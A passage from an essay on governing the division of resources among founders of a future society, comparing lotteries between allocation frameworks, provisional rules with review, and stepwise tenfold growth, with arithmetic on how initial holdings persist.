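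A lottery suits Gaus's view that no rule left in the set is better than another, but it still requires judgement about which frameworks to enter and what chance to give each. With equal odds for each entry, existing holdings have a 50 per cent chance against a single proposal for equal shares, but only 25 per cent if equal shares per person, equal shares per state and equal shares of the revenue are entered separately. Like an early bargain between rivals, a lottery also assumes that the likely winner of a race will take part and that the losers will keep to the result. Risk-averse parties might prefer a compromise between the frameworks to a gamble on one.

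Provisional rules with a review would let founders learn from a choice before it becomes permanent. This depends on the interim winners not controlling the review and on some steps still being reversible by then. Both conditions are more likely to hold if the steps are small. One commenter on Forethought's essay proposes increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and only then doing it again, instead of giving everyone a share of the reachable universe at once. An equal share of the Sun's output is more than ten trillion times the energy an average person uses today, so people could take about thirteen such steps before anyone needed another star.

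The wording of that proposal also includes an initial division of holdings. If one person starts with 1,000 units and her neighbour with 1, and both holdings grow tenfold at every step, she will still have a thousand times as much after the thirteenth step. If the founders instead give each of them 10,000 units at the first step, she will have 11,000 and her neighbour 10,001.
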